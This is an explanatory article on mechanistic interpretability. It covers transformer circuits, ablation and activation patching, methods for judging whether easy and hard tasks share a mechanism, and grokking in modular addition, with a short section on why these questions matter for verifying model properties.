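# How the internal mechanisms behind a neural network's skill change as tasks get harder

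## Background: circuits, difficulty and the four ways a mechanism can change

A neural network computes an output from an input through layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called parameters, on examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies the method the network should use, so we can't tell from a correct answer how the network reached it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking trained networks apart and testing the pieces. In this field, a mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given behaviour. A network that adds both four-digit and eight-digit numbers may use the same mechanism for both or a separate one for each.

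Test scores cannot show which mechanism a network uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A child and a language model might earn the same score on a theory-of-mind test, the child by reasoning about beliefs and the model by matching text patterns memorized in training.

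### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or groups of digits) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position then carries a running list of numbers through the layers. This list does no processing itself and is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel.

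Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Some of a head's parameters determine which positions it reads from, and others determine what it copies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head at the second "Aunt" can match it to the first, copy the word that followed, and so make "Sally" the likely next word.

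The other block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It treats each position separately, passing the stream through a large set of simple nonlinear units called neurons and adding the result back in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the whole update in simplified form:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because the blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can remove or swap one term of the sum and leave the others in place. A component is any part a researcher can test separately in this way, whether a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

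### Circuits, and how to test one

If we draw a neural network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a small part of that graph that accounts for one behaviour. The standard worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On sentences like this, it gives a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

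Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Their output reaches the S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), which steer later heads, called Name Movers, away from the repeated name. The Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output.

Ablation is the simplest test of such a claim. It removes a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. The result depends on what replaces that contribution. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the value to zero, since later components may depend on its usual average, so they used an average over similar sentences with three unrelated names instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes another option, which is to use the component's value from a different single input. Some researchers prefer this because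 zeros and averages can push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

Ablating everything outside the circuit measures faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model. The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the gap between the two names' logits. The circuit was still incomplete, as a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made circuit and model diverge by as much as 87% of the original gap. Ablation can also make a component look dispensable when it does real work. Knocking out all the Name Movers at once shrank the gap by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying.

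Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second while overwriting one component's value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the focus on a place, stays constant.

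The direction of copying matters too. Copying values from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs that component. The two tests can give different results, because restoring one component has no effect if the behaviour requires two together, and breaking one has no visible effect if either is enough on its own.

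Most patching experiments change one component at a time, whereas a harder input changes many at once. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that shifts the logit gap by 0.5 would still shift it by 0.5 after an earlier head has changed. They prove that patching one component at a time generally cannot answer this, at least for idealized connections. They then test it directly on the circuit from GPT-2 small by changing an S-Inhibition head and measuring a Name Mover's influence on the logit gap. That influence shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its usual magnitude, so the effect did carry over in that case, but showing this took a separate experiment.

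### What makes a task harder

A task can get harder in several ways. The input can get longer, as when eight-digit numbers replace four-digit ones. The number of items to track can grow, as when a story puts twenty objects in twenty boxes instead of three in three, though the question is still what one particular box contains. A chain of lookups, in which each answer is the input to the next lookup, can gain steps, or hops. Finding the capital of the country where the Louvre stands takes two hops. Familiar parts can appear in a combination that was not in the training data. Or the task can require an operation the network has not learned, as when a network that adds must also subtract.

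*Compositionality decomposed (2019)* already separated two of these, calling them productivity (handling sequences longer than any in training) and systematicity (recombining known parts and rules). The distinction matters in practice. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained small language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as making 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2. They rewarded the models for correct answers on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models then solved about 70% of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

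But accuracy varied widely even among puzzles of equal length. The smallest model's four-number solutions were right 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another pair, but 61% of the time when they divided a single number by an expression in the other three. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to planning, since the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the three-number expression.

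*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds problems where the familiar method becomes impractical and a different strategy is needed. For example, a small counting problem can be solved by listing the cases, but the general version requires overcounting and then subtracting the excess. After further training on easier problems, the models showed notable gains on larger instances of the same problem, limited gains on new combinations, and little or no gain on problems that required a new strategy. These scores don't directly measure internal mechanisms, but they suggest that findings about longer inputs will not automatically transfer to the other kinds of difficulty.

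Falling accuracy does not show that the mechanism has changed, because a single procedure with a constant error rate per step can produce a steep decline as the number of steps grows. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models released by 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell with length for every model that had to work without running code. Many of the errors occurred in borderline columns, where the model carried a one from a sum of 9 or failed to carry from a sum of 10. The frequency of these errors largely fits a statistical model in which each borderline column goes wrong independently with the same probability p, so an addition with n such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, the answer would be correct about 90% of the time with five borderline columns and about 36% of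 the time with fifty.

### One finished model, or a model before and after training

The question of whether difficulty changes the mechanism runs together two questions that need different experiments.

One question is whether a finished network, with fixed parameters, computes differently on easy and hard inputs. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked this about Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They sorted additions into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, patched the attention heads separately for each class, and compared which heads mattered. They call a model algorithmically stable if its circuits for all the classes lie within a small distance of one another. Comparisons like this need controls, because circuits also vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits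 in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the same name-completion task cluster by prompt format.

The other question is whether learning a harder task changes the mechanism the network used before. Answering it requires comparing at least two snapshots of the parameters taken during training. Li and Subramani (2026) make this kind of comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, though they hold the tasks constant. They followed OLMo-2-1B through its initial training and found that its circuit components recurred most consistently across examples of a task within the first 32 billion tokens, and less consistently after that.

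Answering one question does not answer the other. A finished network can switch between two mechanisms depending on the input, even if both formed early in training and did not change afterwards. Training can also completely rebuild a mechanism, after which the network uses the new version for both easy and hard inputs.

### Reuse, extension, mixing and replacement

Take a pupil who knows every single-digit sum by heart and must now add three-digit numbers.

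Under reuse, the same mechanism handles both the easier and the harder task. For 324 + 251, the pupil only has to recall 4 + 1, 2 + 5 and 3 + 2 and write the results side by side to get 575. This method fails on 347 + 285, where two columns add up to more than 9. If she writes only the last digit of each column's sum, she gets 522 instead of 632. So reuse can fail, and its errors can follow a pattern.

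Extension keeps the old mechanism and adds new parts. To solve 347 + 285, the pupil still recalls that 7 + 5 = 12, but she also writes the 2 and carries the 1 into the next column. If she forgot her single-digit sums, she would get both easy and hard problems wrong, but if she forgot only how to carry, she would still get 7 + 5 right. Researchers look for the same pattern in a network, where ablating the old components should impair both easy and hard tasks, while ablating the new ones should impair only the hard tasks.

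In mixing, several mechanisms run at once and their relative weight changes with difficulty. The pupil estimates the answer as about 630 by rounding the problem to 350 + 280, and gets the last digit, 2, by recalling 7 + 5. Single-digit sums rely almost entirely on recall, and the estimate contributes more as the numbers grow. On larger problems, a pupil who forgot the memorized sums could still get close to the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms (2025)* describes mechanisms that may mix in this way in language models that have to recall which item belongs with which. A model can retrieve an item by its group's position in the list, by the paired word given in the question, or by a pointer that leads straight to the item.

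Replacement means the harder task uses a different mechanism. The pupil uses an abacus for 347 + 285 and doesn't use the sums she memorized, so forgetting them would not affect her answers to the hard problems. She may still answer 7 + 5 from memory, in which case she has two mechanisms and chooses between them by difficulty. If after a term of practice she uses the abacus even for 7 + 5, training has changed how she does the easy task too.

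Real networks rarely fit these categories neatly, and the classification depends on the size of the components being compared. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions, while circuits made of single neurons hardly overlap. Two tasks that share most of their large components may therefore have no procedure in common.

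### Why the answer matters for safety

A developer might verify on short factual questions that some reading of a model's internal values separates true statements from false ones, and then want to rely on that reading for long technical arguments. The step from the simple cases to the hard ones is a conditional argument. Call the mechanism behind the behaviour M and the verified property P. The argument needs four premises:

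1. On simple cases M produces the behaviour, and the behaviour has P because of how M works.
2. On hard cases M still produces the behaviour.
3. M keeps P on the internal values that hard cases feed into it.
4. Nothing else that is active on hard cases cancels or overrides what M contributes.

If all four hold, the behaviour has P on hard cases as well. Under replacement the argument fails, because M no longer produces the behaviour. The behaviour may still have P, just as the abacus may be perfectly accurate, but someone would have to check the abacus itself rather than test the pupil's memory. Under extension M survives, and the argument depends mainly on whether the new parts interfere. A pupil with perfect recall who carries incorrectly still gets wrong totals. Mixing raises the same concern more strongly, because M accounts for a smaller share of the behaviour as the cases get harder.

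Reuse is the most favourable outcome, but even then M may receive values outside the range originally checked. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results describe behaviour only on the prompts in the experiment. In a test of the name-completion circuit, Wang and colleagues added just one sentence, which mentioned the correct name a second time ("Mary had a good day"). The share of cases in which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of the other name had no such effect, so added length was not the cause. The S-Inhibition heads were now also attending to the second "Mary", which the analysis of the circuit had not covered.

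Interference from outside the mechanism also occurs in practice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes tests of the same circuit on altered prompts that it should have been unable to solve, according to the published account of its algorithm. The full model got worse on these prompts, but the isolated circuit still performed well, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as before. A developer who tested only the circuit would have missed the model's decline.

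Developers can skip the inference and test the hard cases directly when they can check the answers. This works for addition because a calculator can grade sums of any length. It is much less useful for a model's long technical arguments if no one available can reliably tell which of their conclusions are true.

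## How researchers tell whether two tasks share a mechanism

When nobody can check a network's answers on hard cases, the safety argument depends on whether the network still uses the mechanism that researchers studied on easy cases. Researchers test this by comparing the circuits for the two tasks. The simplest method counts the parts the circuits have in common. Other methods compare how much each part matters, run one circuit on the other task's inputs, or copy internal values between runs to test for a specific algorithm. These methods can give different results for the same pair of tasks, so the strength of a claim that two tasks share a mechanism depends on the method used.

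### Counting shared parts

The usual count is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common. If two circuits of 10 components each share 8, they contain 12 different components between them, so J = 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

Some of that overlap may not be specific to the two tasks. Suppose 6 of the 8 shared components serve every task the network performs. Without them, each circuit has 4 components left and the two circuits share 2 out of 6, so J falls to 0.33. Chance also adds a little overlap. Two random selections that each contain a fraction p of the network have a J of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 when p is 5%.

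Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) make the best-known case for reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared how GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, performs the name-completion task and a colour task. The colour prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one candidate from the text and copy it. Of the 32 attention heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both.

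The name circuit and the colour circuit largely share the heads that detect repeated words and the heads that copy the answer. They differ mainly between these two stages. The name circuit uses inhibition heads to rule out the wrong name, while the colour circuit uses heads that pass information to the copying heads about which object the question refers to.

An overlap this large is not typical of GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuit the model uses to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. Of that circuit's 18 components, only 3 also appeared in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit.

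They then tested whether the shared heads worked together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads paid less attention to those colours, as expected from the name circuit. Adding a fourth head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to, raised accuracy to 93.7%. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads attended, so this method can't be used to improve a model. But the result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because it tests a connection between components.

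The overlap did not persist in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for the name task and the ten for the colour task had none in common. But at least four of the heads from the name task also acted as copying heads on the colour prompts. Heads can therefore do similar things on both tasks even when the index for the top heads is 0.

Different versions of one task give a closer comparison. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* finds that the isolated name-completion circuit did unexpectedly well on prompts that repeat both names because of the ablation. Blocking every path outside the circuit also blocked the paths that carried information about the second "Mary" to the repetition detectors. The detectors received only the repeated "John", so the isolated circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. With one extra "Mary",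 the circuit's preference for the right name was 1.29 times the full model's, and with two it was 2.59 times.

The researchers then searched for new circuits on these altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads as before, with 10 or 20 edges added to the original 110. The model appears to reuse its circuit if we count heads, where the overlap is 100%, but the result looks like a small extension if we count edges, where the overlap is 92% or 85%.

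### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani measured how much of the overlap between circuits is specific to a task. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, name completion and school science questions, and five language models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then measured consistency within the task:

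reuse = average over examples of |task circuit ∩ example's circuit| / |example's circuit|

The median was 88.6%, so the models mostly relied on the same components from one example to the next. To find out whether these components were particular to the task, Li and Subramani compared two kinds of damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A after ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A after ablating another task's circuit

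Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that any task needs.

Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Their specificity gap was 29.4 points, but reuse across examples of the same task was only 3.9%. A researcher who finds very little overlap between the neurons used for easy and hard sums could conclude that the mechanism had changed, when the neurons used for two sets of easy sums might overlap just as little.

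These findings don't refute Merullo and colleagues' result. They compared only attention heads for the name and colour tasks, so MLP blocks cannot have inflated their 78% overlap. In Li and Subramani's comparisons, only addition separated clearly from the other tasks. When they compared addition with each other task and ablated only the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

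The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani used two automated methods that estimate the effect of patching each component. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. So differences between an easy-task circuit from one study and a hard-task circuit from another may be due more to the search methods than to the model.

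### Ranking every connection

A circuit has a sharp boundary. A connection just below the cut-off is left out, just like one that does nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off with what he calls a soft circuit, which gives every edge e a score:

c(e) = average over examples of (loss with e ablated − loss of the intact model)

Loss measures how wrong the model's output is, so c(e) is the expected rise in error when the edge is missing. Sun scores the edges separately for each subtask, ranks them, and compares the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

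If four edges have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on short sums, and 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on long ones, the top two swap ranks and the others keep theirs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in an edge's rank and n is the number of edges, so here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because it depends only on rank, it doesn't show that the first edge's score fell by more than half.

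Sun calls two soft circuits α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. The number of mechanisms there appear to be depends on the threshold chosen. In Gemma-2-2b, 64 classes of addition form one family at a threshold of 0.4 and about five at 0.6.

Rank correlation also gives all ranks the same weight. Gemma-2-2b has over 79,000 edges, so most of the correlation can come from the order of edges that have little effect. And because c(e) is measured by ablating one edge at a time, it can miss edges that compensate for each other.

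Sun acknowledges that soft circuits can differ even when the model carries out the same procedure. He considers this a strength because, by Occam's razor, a model with duplicate mechanisms for one procedure is needlessly complicated, and he expects it to generalize less well. This supports using the measure to predict performance on new inputs. However, a difference in soft circuits doesn't show that a model has stopped using a verified algorithm on harder inputs. Sun suggests that tests of the algorithm itself could determine this.

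### Running one variant's circuit on another

A more direct test takes the circuit for one variant of a task, ablates everything outside it, and runs it on another variant. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score the result with a normalized form of faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and "empty" means the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than the empty circuit. The shortfall from variant i to variant j is then:

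shortfall = f(j's circuit on j) − f(i's circuit on j)

Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the variation they expect from choosing different test prompts.

Researchers can test whether the circuit for an easy variant of a task works on the hard variant's inputs, and vice versa. If the network reuses the same mechanism, each circuit should work on the other's inputs. If it extends the easy mechanism, the hard circuit should work on easy inputs, but the easy circuit should fail on hard ones because it lacks the new parts. If it replaces the mechanism, both circuits should fail on the other's inputs. If it mixes mechanisms, the results are harder to interpret, since each circuit may recover part of the behaviour on the other variant.

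Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: name completion, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. Some variants changed the wording, and others added a third name, a third number or up to six more boxes. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

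Few of the seven complete failures involved a harder version of the task. Three came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", and three from changing which item in a list the question asked about. The seventh was between a prompt with three names and one with two names and a distracting extra sentence. Transfer worked in at least one direction for every pair that differed in how many boxes there were, how many numbers had to be added or how long the repeated pattern was.

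For these modest increases in difficulty, the results fit reuse or extension of the same mechanism better than outright replacement. They aren't conclusive, because two different mechanisms that partly overlap can also produce one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues also warn that if a model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop in faithfulness may reflect that variant's difficulty rather than a different mechanism.

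The Jaccard index would have predicted these outcomes poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's data had an index of 0.58.

If a researcher pools easy and hard problems and finds one faithful circuit, that circuit may contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 for faithfulness on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of both tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

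A transfer test also has to use the same components on both tasks. A new search on the second task might find different components, so it wouldn't test whether the original ones matter there. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make this distinction in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, a study of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They used prompts made largely of repeated letters to find eight attention heads through which the letter counts shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Then they ablated the same eight heads while the model judged which of two states had more support in sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open". Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers. The heads contribute to both tasks, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether they do the same thing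 in each.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Rai and colleagues warn against assuming that a task has only one mechanism. Conversely, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a search can return different circuits even when the computation has not changed.

Their main task was copying. The model is given a sequence of random words, followed by some other words and the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. To find each circuit, they used a search method that removes an edge whenever the model's output barely changes without it. They ran the search three times for each condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

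The circuits looked specialized, but only slightly: in every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped a little more than two from different bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the difference between circuits was present even when the kind of input was the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the supposedly specialized edges did. They started with the edges common to all conditions and added those found in only one, such as the band with the rarest words. They compared the improvement on that band with the improvement on the others:

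transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

The "rare-word" edges helped with common words 81% to 97% as much as they helped with rare words, depending on the model. The figure would be much lower if these edges did something only rare words need. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough on their own to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

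A likely explanation is that the network has several routes for the same information, so a search that removes edges one by one could keep any one of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a search that penalizes overlap with circuits it has already found. For a single task, this search found several faithful, sparse circuits with distinct structures.

To check that their tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given the other. Direct ablations showed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these six models, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

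The copying experiment controls for noise in the search. It provides little evidence about difficulty, because the four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band. Each connection in its circuits also covers all positions in the text, so the tests could miss specialization that depends on position.

Differences in circuit size can mislead studies of harder tasks. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer word bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Extension predicts this one-way pattern, but the circuits for rarer words were also larger, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the likely cause. Rai and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every circuit the same share of the model's edges.

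The result also depends on which connections researchers leave intact during the test. Some keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the search picked only a few of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An easy-task circuit could then seem to handle hard inputs because the test left in connections that aren't part of it.

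The two warnings are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different structures can perform the same function, so a low Jaccard index is weak evidence of replacement. Rai and colleagues' main evidence is that some circuits fail on other variants, and structural noise alone does not explain those failures.

### Testing a stated algorithm

An interchange intervention tests what a circuit computes, which none of these comparisons reveals. It adds a specific prediction to activation patching. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate steps and proposes where the network stores the result of one step. She then copies that stored value from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

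Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition checks whether the units column produces a carry and stores the result in a particular set of internal values. There is no carry in 24 + 13 = 37, but there is one in 28 + 15 = 43. If the researcher copies only those values from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 47 if it uses this algorithm, because the units digit stays 7 and the carry raises the tens digit by one. The model could not produce 47 simply by copying the second problem's answer, which is 43. The score is the share of such predictions that are correct over many pairs of problems.

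The same method can also be used across levels of difficulty. A researcher can copy the model's internal value for the carry from a two-digit problem into an eight-digit one. If the output again changes as predicted, the model uses the carry in the same form in both problems. This would be much stronger evidence of reuse than a list of shared heads, though only for the carry and not for the rest of the calculation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions on their copying task and found that the models' internal values could be swapped between frequency bands.

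An interchange can succeed for more than one proposed algorithm on the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to earlier work that found this in tiny networks that compute Boolean functions. A failed interchange does not rule out the algorithm, because the proposed location may be wrong instead.

A strong claim that a harder task reuses a mechanism would therefore require transfer in both directions, successful interchanges between easy and hard inputs, and a baseline from repeated searches on the same inputs.

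| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Two searches selected many of the same parts | Whether those parts are specific to the tasks or do the same work in both |
| Rank correlation of soft circuits | Connections have a similar order of importance in both subtasks | Whether the algorithm is the same, or what connections do jointly |
| Transfer between variants | One variant's circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on another | Whether that circuit contains one mechanism or several |
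| Interchange intervention | An internal value has the effect that a stated algorithm predicts | Whether a different algorithm would pass the same test |

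## Grokking and phase changes: when a general mechanism displaces memorization

An interchange intervention tests a stated algorithm, but for most behaviours no one has worked one out. The best-known exception is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. A small transformer can memorize the sums in its training data or learn a general method that also works on new sums. Often it memorizes first and generalizes much later, which researchers call grokking. Because researchers know the general algorithm, they can track how it displaces memorization inside a single network.

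### The discovery

*Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) first described the effect in two-layer transformers that learned to fill in tables of mathematical operations. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6. They had to work out the missing entries from the others, much as in a sudoku.

In the most striking run, the network trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 parameter updates. It made almost no progress on the other half for 100,000 updates, and took nearly a million to do equally well on both halves.

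With less training data, networks took longer to generalize. When Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, using 25–30% of the table of possible combinations, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Harder operations also needed more data. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y, tended to need less than similar ones that don't, such as x − y. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training examples but did not generalize in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

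Grokking occurs on chains of lookups as well as arithmetic tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports it on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the training setup slightly unusual.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the whole algorithm that one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

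The algorithm adds numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so adding the angles gives the remainder after dividing by 12.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself. It adds two angles, x and y, with the standard identities:

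cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, the cosine of their sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum's angle. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1. In the transformer, the embedding provides the sines and cosines, the attention and MLP blocks apply the trigonometric identities, and the final conversion to logits compares the sum with each candidate.

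A single circle with 113 positions would leave very little margin, since the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On each one, moving from one number to the next turns the angle by k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. An answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five. For inputs a and b, the logit of candidate c is approximately:

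logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five key frequencies

This formula, in which the αₖ are five fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Ablations also support it. Removing any one key frequency from the output made the network perform much worse, and removing everything except the key frequencies reduced its loss by 70%.

### What changes before accuracy does

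Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed even when accuracy is flat. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits, so it shows how well the general mechanism would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits, so it shows how well the network could do from memory.

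| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, which lasted 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the network kept answering the training sums correctly, but the rise in excluded loss shows that it was relying less on memory and more on the angles. Testing only accuracy, on either familiar or unseen sums, would not have revealed this change.

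Accuracy on unseen sums jumped during cleanup, after the general mechanism had formed. Both mechanisms contribute to the logits for an unseen sum, and memorization can give a wrong answer a high logit. Suppose memorization gives a wrong answer a logit of 10 and the general mechanism gives the right answer a logit of 2. If the 2 rises to 9, the network is still wrong. If the 10 then falls to 8, the network is right. Both logits can change gradually, but accuracy on that sum switches from 0 to 1 when the right answer's logit becomes the larger one. When this happens for many sums at about the same time, overall accuracy jumps.

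The network used both memorization and a general mechanism for thousands of epochs, and by the end the general mechanism had almost replaced memorization. However, this happened as the amount of training increased, while the difficulty of the sums stayed the same.

Researchers can compute these progress measures only in hindsight, because doing so requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

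### Why training favours the general mechanism

If memorization already gets every training sum right, it isn't obvious why training would replace it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this with weight decay, a common part of training that pushes all the parameters towards zero. Training then minimizes two things together:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

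Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when the network gets every training answer right, it can reduce the prediction loss further by making its correct logits larger. Larger logits usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. A mechanism is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Training therefore gradually strengthens an efficient mechanism and weakens an inefficient one.

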